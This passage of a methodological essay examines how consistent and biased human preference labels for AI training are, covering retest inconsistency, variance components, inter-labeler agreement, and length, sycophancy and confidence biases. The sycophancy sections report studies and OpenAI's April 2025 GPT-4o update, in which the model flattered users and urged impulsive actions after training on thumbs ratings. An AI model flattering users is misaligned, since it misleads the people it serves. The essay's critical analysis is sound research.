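Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgments in two datasets that other researchers had collected, PRISM and PluriHarms. The full PRISM dataset contains 68,371 model answers, according to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the same person had scored the same or similar material at least 15 points apart. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

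Neither percentage is a retest rate. Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the rest, people may have given different scores because the answers were different. An appendix lists 43,933 similar PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, instead of 683, with 55% classed as inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain the difference. Many of the 43,933 pairs may also be different answers to one prompt, because PRISM participants rated up to four models' answers to each opening prompt.

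In 44 of the 136 pairs, the prompt, answer and model were identical, and the two scores differed by 35 points on average. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

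These cases show that large inconsistencies happen, but not how often. Ghafouri and colleagues selected them because the scores were at least 15 points apart, and they don't report how many identical pairs got similar scores. All 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, were classified as non-attitudes, but this isn't independent evidence because content type helped define that category.

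The 44 pairs also may not test consistency over time, although Ghafouri and colleagues assume they do. According to *PRISM-X*, participants chose one model after the opening turn and then rated two of its answers at every later turn. Two short answers to the same prompt could easily be identical, so some of the 44 pairs may be ratings given seconds apart, on a slider that hid the numbers. A difference between those ratings would show how imprecisely people use the slider, but not whether their opinions last.

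PluriHarms has no identical repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues used seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged that three of the pairs made the same request in different words. A person's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the 281 comparisons on these three pairs. The average scores suggest that the gaps have different causes.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average scores | Gaps above 30 points |
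|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6 and 6 | 5% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48 and 49 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | 80 and 65 | 24% |

On the app prompts, people's ratings changed in both directions and the changes cancelled out. On the reactor prompts, the average rating fell by 15 points, which is a systematic shift. The two reactor prompts may not be equally harmful, since only the first asks how to increase reactivity "rapidly". Almost everyone rated the Goldman Sachs prompts near zero, which left little room for large gaps.

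In each of the other four pairs, a single member of Ghafouri's team judged one prompt to be more harmful. In 7.9% of 392 comparisons, people rated the milder prompt more harmful by over 15 points. One person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Some of these ratings may be careless, but others may reflect a different view of harm.

### Are consistent labelers stricter?

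In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent labelers tended to give milder harm ratings. The less consistent half of the labelers scored prompts 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and inconsistency correlated with average harm rating at −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent labelers reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

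To measure inconsistency for these figures, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this variance by the variance expected in random sets of the same person's ratings. This isn't a retest, so someone who sees real differences between five privacy prompts gets a high ratio even if they would repeat every rating exactly.

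The scale's upper limit could also produce the link, because people who score near 100 have less room to vary. Suppose a lenient person rates five harmful prompts 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and five mild ones 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. A strict person rates every prompt 30 points higher, up to the maximum of 100, so their harmful prompts get 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100, and their mild ones run from 30 to 70. The variance on the harmful prompts is 250 for the lenient person and 20 for the strict one.

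Dividing by each person's overall variance only partly corrects for this. That variance is about 1,220 for the lenient person and 760 for the strict one, so their ratios on the harmful prompts are 0.20 and 0.03. The strict person looks far more consistent on these prompts, although both apply a fixed standard without error. On the mild prompts, the strict person looks less consistent, with a ratio of 0.33 against 0.20. The overall effect therefore depends on how many themes lie near the top of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report checking for this, for example by repeating the analysis without the most extreme ratings.

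The 18.6% is hard to interpret for other reasons. It appears to come from simulated panels of five labelers, which judged a prompt "harmful" if most members scored it above 50. Panels of only consistent labelers reversed 17 of the verdicts reached by panels drawn from everyone, and panels of only inconsistent labelers reversed 11. Ghafouri and colleagues don't say how many prompts the percentage is based on. If the percentage combines both sets of reversals, removing the inconsistent labelers alone changed about 11% of verdicts.

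Removing half of the labelers at random would also reverse some close verdicts, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't report that comparison. A panel without its more lenient members will call more prompts harmful, whether or not those members were wrong. The paper leaves open whether filtering labelers in this way would improve a reward model.

### Noise or a change of mind

A labeler who answers the same question differently a week later may have been careless on one of the two days, or may have changed their mind. In training, a developer would want to average out careless errors, but would probably want to keep the later answer if the labeler had good reasons for changing it.

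Repeating a question within a session and between sessions can help to separate changes in a labeler's preference from random variation. Suppose Ana and Ben see a kidney scenario twice in each of five sessions. Ana picks patient A in the first three sessions and patient B in the last two. Ben picks patient A with a probability of 60% every time. On average, both pick patient B 40% of the time. Ana's two answers within a session always match, but her answers from different sessions differ in 60% of comparisons. Ben's answers differ in an average of 48% of comparisons, both within and between sessions.

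Keswani and colleagues' design allows this comparison because each repeated scenario appeared twice per session, but their stability score pools all the answers. They looked for change mainly by fitting a separate decision rule to each person's 60 choices in each session. A person's rules agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (correlation −0.12).

For people who were unsteady on both counts, the neural network's errors also increased with the number of questions asked since it was trained. The increase was clear in three of four tests and just short of significance in the fourth. The error rate should have stayed flat if people's preferences and noise were both constant, so the increase suggests that some people's preferences did change. However, people who grew bored and careless in later sessions would produce the same pattern.

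Other signs of change are less convincing, because random answers can produce them. If someone answered 60 questions per session by tossing a coin, the fitted rule would give small, arbitrary weights to many features, and the weights would differ between sessions. That person would seem to consider many factors and keep revising their importance. Keswani and colleagues found this pattern in the group whose answers and rules were both unstable, and they mention random answering as a possible explanation. They measure how far a person's rule has moved by adding up the squared changes between sessions, so the total can only increase. Its correlation with session number in that group (0.74) is therefore not evidence of a lasting change. The group also answered faster than people with unstable answers but stable rules, which fits carelessness better than reconsideration.

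People with steady answers also changed, relying more and more over the sessions on the feature that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues suggest that they may have been tired and saving effort, or may have been working out what they cared about. A developer should trust their early answers more if they were tired, and their later answers more if they were learning. The choices alone can't show which explanation is right, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons. Those reasons need checking too, because people whose choices relied on few features tended to report that more had mattered.

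Repeating some items is a cheap way to measure how consistent a project's labelers are. For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each labeler's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Their view that 15 to 20 repeats per person give a reliable estimate is optimistic. If a labeler's true retest agreement is 80%, an estimate from 20 repeats has a standard uncertainty of 9 percentage points. That is precise enough to catch most people who click at random, but not to rank ordinary labelers.

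Repeatability can be estimated more precisely for a whole project than for one labeler. A hundred labelers with 20 repeats each would give 2,000 comparisons, with an uncertainty of about one percentage point if the comparisons were independent. If half of the repeats came later in the same session and the other half at least a week later, the project could also measure how much of the disagreement appears only with time.

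## Do results hold with other labelers or another task design?

A labeler who gives the same answer every time can still disagree with other labelers, and may answer differently when the screen or the question changes. Factories use a standard study called gauge repeatability and reproducibility, or gauge R&R, to separate such sources of variation. Several operators measure the same parts several times with the same gauge, and an analyst calculates how much of the variation comes from the parts, the operators and repeated measurement.

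### The factory study, with answer pairs in place of parts

In a *crossed* study, every operator measures every part. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle*, write each reading as

Y_ijk = μ + O_i + P_j + (OP)_ij + ε_ijk

μ is the overall mean, O_i is how much operator i generally reads high or low, and P_j is how far part j differs from the average part. The interaction (OP)_ij is how much operator i reads part j high or low beyond O_i, and ε_ijk is the random variation in repeat k.

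For preference labels, labelers replace operators, answer pairs replace parts, and occasions replace repeats. Suppose the reading is a score that is positive when the labeler prefers answer A. Then O_i is labeler i's general lean towards A, which might arise because A always appears first, and P_j is how strongly labelers on average prefer A in pair j. The interaction covers differences in taste. For example, a labeler who likes bullet points will favour A more than others do in the pairs where A has them.

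The variance of ε is the repeatability variance, σ_R². The reproducibility variance is σ_O² + σ_OP², and the gauge's total variance is σ_R² + σ_O² + σ_OP². Variation between parts doesn't count as error, because the gauge is meant to detect it. ISO's reproducibility variance includes the repeatability variance, but the factory version leaves it out, as Takeshita, Morita and Suzuki (2026) point out in *Bootstrap-based estimation and inference for measurement precision under ISO 5725*.

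The analyst estimates these variances from *mean squares*, which are sums of squared deviations divided by the number of independent deviations. With o operators, p parts and n repeats, the estimates are

σ_R² = MS_R

σ_OP² = (MS_OP − MS_R) / n

σ_O² = (MS_O − MS_OP) / (pn)

σ_P² = (MS_P − MS_OP) / (on)

Jiang and Yang give the first three, and *A statistical note on extending Christensen's limits of agreement with the mean* (2025) gives the equivalent of the fourth. Each subtraction removes the variation that the smaller sources would produce by themselves. For example, two operators' averages would differ a little even if neither operator were biased.

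In this example with invented numbers, Mia and Noor each score three answer pairs on two occasions, from −5 (B is far better) to +5 (A is far better).

| Labeler | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 2, 4 | 1, 3 | −2, −2 | 1 |
| Noor | 3, 3 | −2, 0 | −5, −5 | −1 |

The mean squares are 1 for repeats, 3 for the interaction, 12 for labelers and 43 for pairs. The estimated variances follow from the formulas.

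| Source | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats | 1 | 1.0 |
| Labeler-by-pair interaction | (3 − 1) / 2 | 1.0 |
| Labelers | (12 − 3) / 6 | 1.5 |
| Pairs | (43 − 3) / 4 | 10.0 |

The instrument therefore accounts for 3.5 of the total variance of 13.5, or 26%. If one labeler judges a pair twice and the developer averages the scores, the error variance falls only from 3.5 to 3.0, because the labeler's lean and tastes affect both scores. Averaging one score from each of two labelers would cost the same and reduce the error variance to 1.75.

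The size of the error also depends on what the scores are used for. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on a version of this analysis called generalizability theory, separates errors that change the order of the items from errors that shift every item up or down. Mia's general lean towards A doesn't affect which pair Mia finds most favourable to A, so the error variance of a single score is 2.0 when the scores are used to rank pairs. The lean does affect which answer wins on a given pair, such as pair 2, where Mia preferred A both times and Noor never did.

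These estimates are very uncertain. Jiang and Yang's formula gives a 95% interval of 0.4 to 4.9 for the repeat variance of 1.0. The labeler variance is even less certain, since it depends on a single difference between two people. A common factory design uses ten parts, two operators and two repeats, so its estimate of operator variance also depends on a single difference. That may be tolerable for a micrometer, but a labeling study needs many more than two labelers because people's tastes in answers vary a good deal.

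### When the reading is a choice

Takeshita and Suzuki (2020), in *Precision for binary measurement methods and results under beta-binomial distributions*, show how to split the variation for one item when each reading has only two possible values. Let p_i be the probability that labeler i chooses A, and let p be the average of these probabilities. Then

repeatability variance = average of p_i(1 − p_i)

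between-labeler variance = variance of p_i

and the two add up to p(1 − p).

For a pair whose labels split 50–50, the total variance is always 0.25. This is all repeatability variance if the labelers are each undecided, and all between-labeler variance if half of them firmly prefer one response and half the other.

Takeshita and Suzuki apply the method to a food-safety trial in which ten laboratories each tested for the bacterium *Listeria* five times. Eight laboratories detected it every time, and two detected it three times out of five. The estimated variance was 0.060 within laboratories (repeatability) and 0.016 between them, so nearly 80% of the variation came from differences between repeat tests in the same laboratory. If ten labelers each judged an answer pair five times and showed the same pattern, eight would choose answer A every time and two would choose it three times out of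 five.

Comparing many pairs is harder, because the same lean has different effects on different pairs. On the log-odds scale, a lean of 0.5 towards A raises a 50% chance of choosing A to 62%, but raises a 95% chance only to 97%. Analysts therefore put the factory model inside a logistic function. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) do this for AI judges in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, where the log-odds of choosing A are

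a_j q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc + ε_ijc

In this formula, q_i is the panel's shared preference on item i, a_j is how strongly judge j follows it, and b_j is the judge's lean towards A. A change in conditions, such as swapping the order of the answers, adds δ_c for every judge and κ_jc for judge j alone. Estimating these terms takes far more judgments from human labelers than from AI judges, because a human labeler records only which answer they picked, while an AI judge gives a probability for each choice.

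### How often two labelers agree

Few preference datasets come from a fully crossed study. Most developers report only how often two people chose the same answer. Stiennon and colleagues (OpenAI, 2020) found that researchers comparing summaries agreed with one another 73% of the time, and that hired labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT, 2022) reported 73% agreement among the labelers who produced the training data and 77% among a second group from the same vendors. Bai and colleagues (Anthropic, 2022) found about 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers.

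Recent figures look lower. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had pairs of graduate students relabel 720 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset, and the two students agreed on 59%. In MultiPref, a dataset with two crowdworkers and two screened experts for each comparison, the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, according to Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*

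Much of the apparent decline may come from ties. Without ties, two people choosing at random agree half the time, so 73% agreement becomes 0.46 after correcting for chance. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students could also answer "none". They chose A, B and "none" 43%, 37% and 20% of the time, which gives a chance agreement of 36%, so their 59% becomes 0.36. Correcting Anthropic's 63% for chance gives 0.26. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) cites a typical range of 0.3 to 0.5 for tests of user preference, so none of these projects is unusual.

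Raters can also agree almost perfectly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 AI answers, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.967. This shows that the nine applied the same standard, but not that people from elsewhere would apply it too.

The variance components explain why. Suppose preferences shared by all pools of labelers have a variance of 5, preferences specific to one pool a variance of 4, and everything else a variance of 1. Scores from two labelers in the same pool share the first two components, so they correlate at (5 + 4)/10, or 0.9. Scores from two labelers in different pools share only the first, so they correlate at 5/10, or 0.5. A study of one pool will find a correlation of 0.9, however many labelers it includes.

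### Comparing one pool with another

To detect the pool's own contribution, somebody has to give the same items to a second pool. Wong and colleagues devised *cross-replication reliability* for this purpose. Their statistic, cross-kappa, compares labels from collection X only with labels from collection Y:

κ_x = 1 − d_o / d_e

The observed disagreement d_o is the average disagreement between a label from X and a label from Y on the same item. The expected disagreement d_e is the average over all pairs of a label from X and a label from Y, regardless of item. For choices, the disagreement between two labels is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. If labels on the same item differ 30% of the time and labels paired at random differ 50% of the time, κ_x is 0.4.

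A low κ_x can mean that the pools differ or that both are erratic. Wong and colleagues therefore also calculate

normalized κ_x = κ_x / √(IRR_X × IRR_Y)

where IRR_X and IRR_Y are the chance-corrected agreement within each pool. In the example, if agreement is 0.50 within one pool and 0.45 within the other, the normalized value is 0.4/0.47, or 0.84. A perfect replication gives 1 even when the labelers within each pool often disagree. The normalized value approximates the correlation that the two pools' average labels would have with the noise removed.

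They applied both statistics to four million judgments of facial expressions. People in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur watched short video clips and marked the emotions they saw. The clips, platform and labeling template were the same in each city. The last two columns below give κ_x, with the normalized value in brackets.

| Emotion | Within Mexico City | Within Budapest | Within Kuala Lumpur | Mexico City and Budapest | Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur |
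|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.52 (0.91) | 0.60 (0.96) |
| Sadness | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.47 (0.91) | 0.49 (0.85) |
| Awe | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.08 (0.69) | 0.04 (0.21) |
| Contemplation | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.07 (0.90) | 0.04 (0.19) |
| Contentment | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.27 (0.85) | −0.03 (−0.06) |

The results for contentment show most clearly why agreement within one pool of labelers is not enough to rely on. People in Mexico City agreed with one another reasonably well, and people in Kuala Lumpur agreed even better, but there was no agreement between the two cities. A developer with labels from only one city would have had no reason to suspect this. The figures don't show whether people in the two cities saw different things in the faces or used the word "contentment" differently.

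The normalized values are sensitive to small changes in κ_x when agreement within the pools is low. For awe in Mexico City and Budapest, the divisor is only 0.12, so lowering or raising κ_x by 0.02 would move the normalized value from 0.69 to about 0.52 or 0.86. Wong and colleagues gave no confidence intervals and left them to future work.

### Collecting the same labels again

Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, applied cross-replication reliability and several other checks to nine datasets, each collected three to five times. Five of the datasets came from one task, in which 15 people per video marked the people, places, events or organizations relevant to a news broadcast. The researchers ran this task three times, at least three months apart.

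Agreement between individuals was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.25 and 0.44, but the share of people who marked each item as relevant had a rank correlation of 0.85 to 0.91 between runs. These results are consistent, because if two runs each draw 15 people from the same population and alpha is 0.4, their averages should correlate at about 15 × 0.4 / (1 + 14 × 0.4), or 0.91. Rejecting such a dataset because its alpha is below the usual threshold of 0.6 would discard averages that change little between runs.

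This is reassuring for developers who can pay for many labels per item, but it doesn't extend to other kinds of labeler. All three runs used the same platform and qualifications, and people could take part more than once. Inel and colleagues also examined a fourth collection of facial-expression labels from an international pool. Agreement in that pool was 0.13, compared with 0.23 to 0.50 in the three cities, and its labels correlated poorly with the others. Inel and colleagues advise collecting labels for such tasks from separate, demographically similar pools and comparing the results.

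Agreement can also change between runs. In a task that asked at least 68 people to classify the complaint in each of 20 clothing reviews, alpha ranged from 0.20 to 0.41 over five weekly runs with new people. For 20 tweets about disasters, it stayed between 0.59 and 0.72. Someone who ran the review task once might have reported the data's quality as either 0.20 or 0.41. Inel and colleagues recommend running a pilot several times before collecting a large set of labels.

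### Who labels, and which model wins

The best comparison of two labeler pools for preference labels is Jha's analysis of MultiPref, which contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two experts labeled each comparison. Labelers from the same pool often disagreed, so Jha concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too. The two pools still gave different labels to 23.6% of these and named opposite winners in 9.2%. On the MT-Bench benchmark, its creators and recruited experts named opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 similar cases.

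Ordinary inconsistency could produce the 9.2% that Jha attributes to a difference between crowdworkers and experts. If there are no ties and every labeler in both pools picks the more popular answer with probability 0.8, both pools will be unanimous on 46% of comparisons and will name opposite winners in 11% of those, even though the pools are identical. To isolate the effect of the pool, Jha would have to compare the 9.2% with the reversal rate between two sets of labelers from the same pool.

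The models' overall scores are better evidence of a real difference. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If the pools were identical and every label were independent, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 1 point. Labels from the same person aren't independent, so some of the excess may come from a few prolific labelers.

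All six models kept their ranks when the labeler pool changed. Jha calculates that this was partly luck, since a change of this size would alter the order of six models 28% of the time. With ten models evenly spaced over the same range of win rates, the order would change 86% of the time, and with twenty it would almost always change. A reward model learns from individual comparisons, whose labels vary more between pools than a ranking of six models does.

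Jha could not repeat the analysis on two other well-known datasets, PRISM and HelpSteer2. No two people rated the same item in PRISM, and HelpSteer2 was released without labeler identities.

A ranking based on very few labelers, even of only a few models, may not hold with other labelers. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, re-examined their own benchmark, in which eight language models summarized the emotion of Bangla sentences in one to five emojis. Three Bangla speakers scored every model's output for 290 sentences on a scale of 1 to 5. In the usual test, which averages the three people's scores and treats the sentences as a sample, 19 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the three people as a sample too, no pair differed significantly.

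The reason is the interaction term. One person gave an extra 0.33 points for each additional emoji, another gave 0.09 and the third gave nothing extra. The mean square for the interaction between models and people was 20.25, compared with 11.85 for the models. The error variance of a model's average score is

σ_sr² / n_r + σ_ps² / n_p + σ_psr² / (n_p n_r)

where s stands for models, r for raters and p for sentences, and n_r and n_p are the numbers of raters and sentences. Only more raters can reduce the first term. It comes to 0.068/3 here, which gives each average a standard uncertainty of 0.15 points even with unlimited sentences. The best and worst models were only 0.34 points apart.

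Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that 27 raters would make the ranking reliable. This is too optimistic, because they appear to have counted all the observed spread between the models as real. The eight models' average scores have a variance of 0.014, while the raters' differing tastes alone would produce about 0.023 if all the models were equally good. Three people scoring emojis are an extreme case, but differences in taste also limit what a developer can learn from thousands of comparisons by a handful of labelers.

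### Scores, choices and the layout of the screen

Developers usually collect choices rather than separate scores because they believe people make choices more consistently. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this by having 33 students judge the same answers in both formats, at different times and in a different order. The students scored single answers from 1 to 5, and they also compared two answers at a time and chose A, B or neither. The researchers then turned each student's scores into a choice by taking the higher-scoring answer.

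| Comparison | Same choice | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two students, separate scores | 54% | 0.38 |
| Two students, direct choices | 59% | 0.40 |
| One student, separate scores and direct choices | 60% | 0.50 |

Direct choices were hardly more consistent than choices derived from scores. One reason may be that a generous student gives both answers higher scores, so the generosity cancels out in the comparison. The pairs on which two students strongly disagreed overlapped by only about a quarter between the formats, so most of these pairs were not ambiguous in themselves.

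Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things, partly because agreement between formats was weaker than agreement within one. But it was weaker only after they removed the pairs on which two students had strongly disagreed within a format, which necessarily raises agreement within formats. In the full data, a student's choices in the two formats agreed slightly more than two students' choices in the same format. Ordinary inconsistency also accounts for some of the 40% of choices that changed between formats. In the three-day retest of chatbot answers described earlier, people changed 32% of their choices with no change of format. Having students repeat each format would have shown how many more choices changed because of the format.

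Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgments of visual appeal, experts' rankings were closer to the consensus when they made choices (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than when they gave scores (0.71 to 0.87). The experts used the scale very differently, with one giving the highest or lowest score 10% of the time and another 81%. They also differed in how often they declared ties when making choices, from none to 26% of their answers.

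Labelers' preferences may depend more on whether they see the two answers together than on how they record their judgments. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), labelers used the same 1-to-7 scale whether they scored answers one at a time or side by side. The two sets of scores implied different preferences in 58% of 500 comparisons. The researchers suggest that people attend to different qualities when they can see a second answer.

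The way a labeling task arranges the same questions can affect the model trained on its labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern et al., 2023) randomly assigned people to five versions of a task that asked whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. One version put both questions on a single screen, and the others split them up in different ways and orders. The share of tweets marked as hateful or offensive differed considerably between versions. Language models trained separately on each version's labels also differed in accuracy and predictions. A developer who tests a model only on labels from the task version that produced its training data will not notice such a difference.

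## How can systematic bias be found when no true value is known?

Having another team label the same pairs, or changing the screen, reveals only errors that differ between teams or screens, so an error that every team makes on every screen goes undetected. The technician found the balance's half-gram offset by weighing a certified reference mass, but no institute certifies which of two chatbot answers is better.

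### Length and quality in one sum

Suppose labelers favour longer answers. Let d be how much better answer A really is than answer B on the Bradley-Terry scale, and let b be the advantage an answer gets for every extra 100 words. Then

P(A over B) = σ(d + b × length difference)

with the length difference in hundreds of words. If A is 100 words longer and 73% of labelers choose it, the sum d + b is 1.0, and the labels alone can't divide it into its two parts. Collecting 10,000 independent labels instead of 100 only reduces the sum's standard uncertainty from 0.23 to 0.02.

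Comparing many pairs with different length gaps doesn't isolate length bias either, because longer answers are often better. If 100 extra words add 0.3 through useful detail and 0.2 through bias, a regression of choices on length will give the sum, 0.5.

To separate length bias from the effect of quality, someone has to vary length independently of quality. A developer could pad an answer with sentences that add nothing and have labelers compare it with the original. If 60% choose the padded version, the estimated bias is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 in log-odds. This estimate is probably somewhat low, because padding wastes the reader's time, which makes the answer slightly worse.

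### Length

Most evidence on length comes from existing labels, so it measures the sum of any bias and any real advantage of longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a test in which a language model, told to prefer the longer answer, reproduced 57.1% of human choices in Arena and 57.7% in PRISM. In PRISM, Chen and colleagues found that an answer one standard deviation longer than others to the same prompt scored 5.56 points higher on the 100-point scale, after adjusting for the model, the answer's position and 11 other text features. The effect was 1.68 points larger in conversations about controversial topics, so a single length correction would not fit every prompt.

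Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, came closer to varying length independently. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, with instructions that called for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" analysis, precision and so on. When 51 lawyers compared the results, they chose the version meant to be better 66.9% of the time. But that version was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so always choosing the longer version would have matched the intended ranking far more often than the lawyers did.

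Yang and colleagues then had the model rewrite the weaker answers, which had been shorter than the excellent ones, to be longer by about the same margin. Twelve of the lawyers compared 300 of these new pairs. The excellent answers hadn't changed, but their win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

On the Bradley-Terry scale, the excellent answers led by 0.86 before the change and trailed by 0.25 after it. If the rewriting reversed the effect of length and changed nothing else, then

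d + length effect = 0.86

d − length effect = −0.25

so d is about 0.30 and the length effect about 0.56. Yang and colleagues did a similar calculation with percentages and attributed about 66% of the excellent answers' original advantage to length. With only 12 lawyers, the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 94%.

The experiment still doesn't isolate length bias, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, because the longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis. Their data also cast doubt on the formula. The better version won 64%, 67%, 71% and 66% of the original comparisons, in order from the smallest length gaps to the largest. The lawyers may have responded to which answer was longer but hardly at all to how much longer, in which case a correction proportional to word count would be wrong.

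Maths problems allow a cleaner test, because a writer can shorten or lengthen a solution and keep it correct. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses such solutions to check whether length leads reward models to score a wrong answer above a correct one. The long versions average 477 words. The same solutions would also work for testing human labelers. The paper also cites evidence that existing methods of removing length bias often overcorrect.

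### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early study of *sycophancy*, the tendency to seek people's approval in unwanted ways. It used GPT-4 to compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then fitted a logistic model to see which features predicted the labelers' choices. Any one feature changed the probability that labelers would choose an answer by at most about 6 percentage points, and agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors. Labelers also favoured truthful answers.

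An assistant should agree with a user who is right, but the 2023 analysis accounted for this only through GPT-4's comparison of truthfulness. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) sorted 41,783 interactions by whether the user's claim was valid. They used a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user. Its classifications of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test items. The table shows the share of pairs in which labelers preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less, in percentage points.

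| User's claim | Anthropic | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is reasonable, since it also appears where the user is right. But Arena's visitors preferred agreement most strongly where the user's claim was invalid. For such claims, labelers for Community Alignment, a dataset collected in five countries to study differences in values, slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the two projects led people to judge differently. But the prompts and answers also differed. Some of the categories may contain little more than 100 pairs, which would give a gap an uncertainty of about 7 points.

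In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 804 people to read an AI answer that either affirmed or questioned someone's behaviour in a described conflict. Another 800 discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to affirm or question their behaviour. In both experiments, people rated the affirming answers about 9% higher in quality. Random assignment rules out the possibility that better answers happened to be more agreeable, but the instruction to affirm may have changed the text in other ways.

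### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and several other changes had each looked beneficial but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that this probably amplified the shift. It did not report how much of the shift came from the ratings alone. In an earlier statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused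 too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. Its offline tests looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares the results, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

The A/B test used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It therefore probably had the same bias as the feedback used in training, like a faulty balance checked against another with the same fault. A larger test would have measured users' approval more precisely but would not have shown that approval was the wrong thing to measure. The experts' impressions were less precise, but the experts were judging the model against OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy.

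### Confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They told language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, without showing the instructions to the labelers. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and another scored overall quality. The researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

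Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. Assertiveness correlated with quality scores at 0.68, but this figure combines the effect of tone with any real difference in quality.

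The comparison with the researchers' own checks is better evidence of bias than the correlation, although Hosking and colleagues concede that their checks were not strictly unbiased. The models date from 2023, so the size of the effect may differ today. Answer length may have a similar influence. In the 2026 analysis of PRISM, participants rated longer answers as more factual and informative, but Chen and colleagues did not independently check the facts, so the longer answers may have contained more facts.

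### Substitutes for a true value

A developer can create pairs with a known winner by damaging one of two good answers, for example by changing a medication dose. Hosking and colleagues similarly swapped in answers to a different prompt. Labelers scored these lower than the other answer in the pair over 97% of the time, yet the study's crowdworkers missed many factual errors. Items with obvious defects therefore test little besides attention. Labelers also marked the swapped answers as less factual and more self-contradictory. Neither quality depends on the prompt, so a bad overall impression had apparently affected their judgment of the details.

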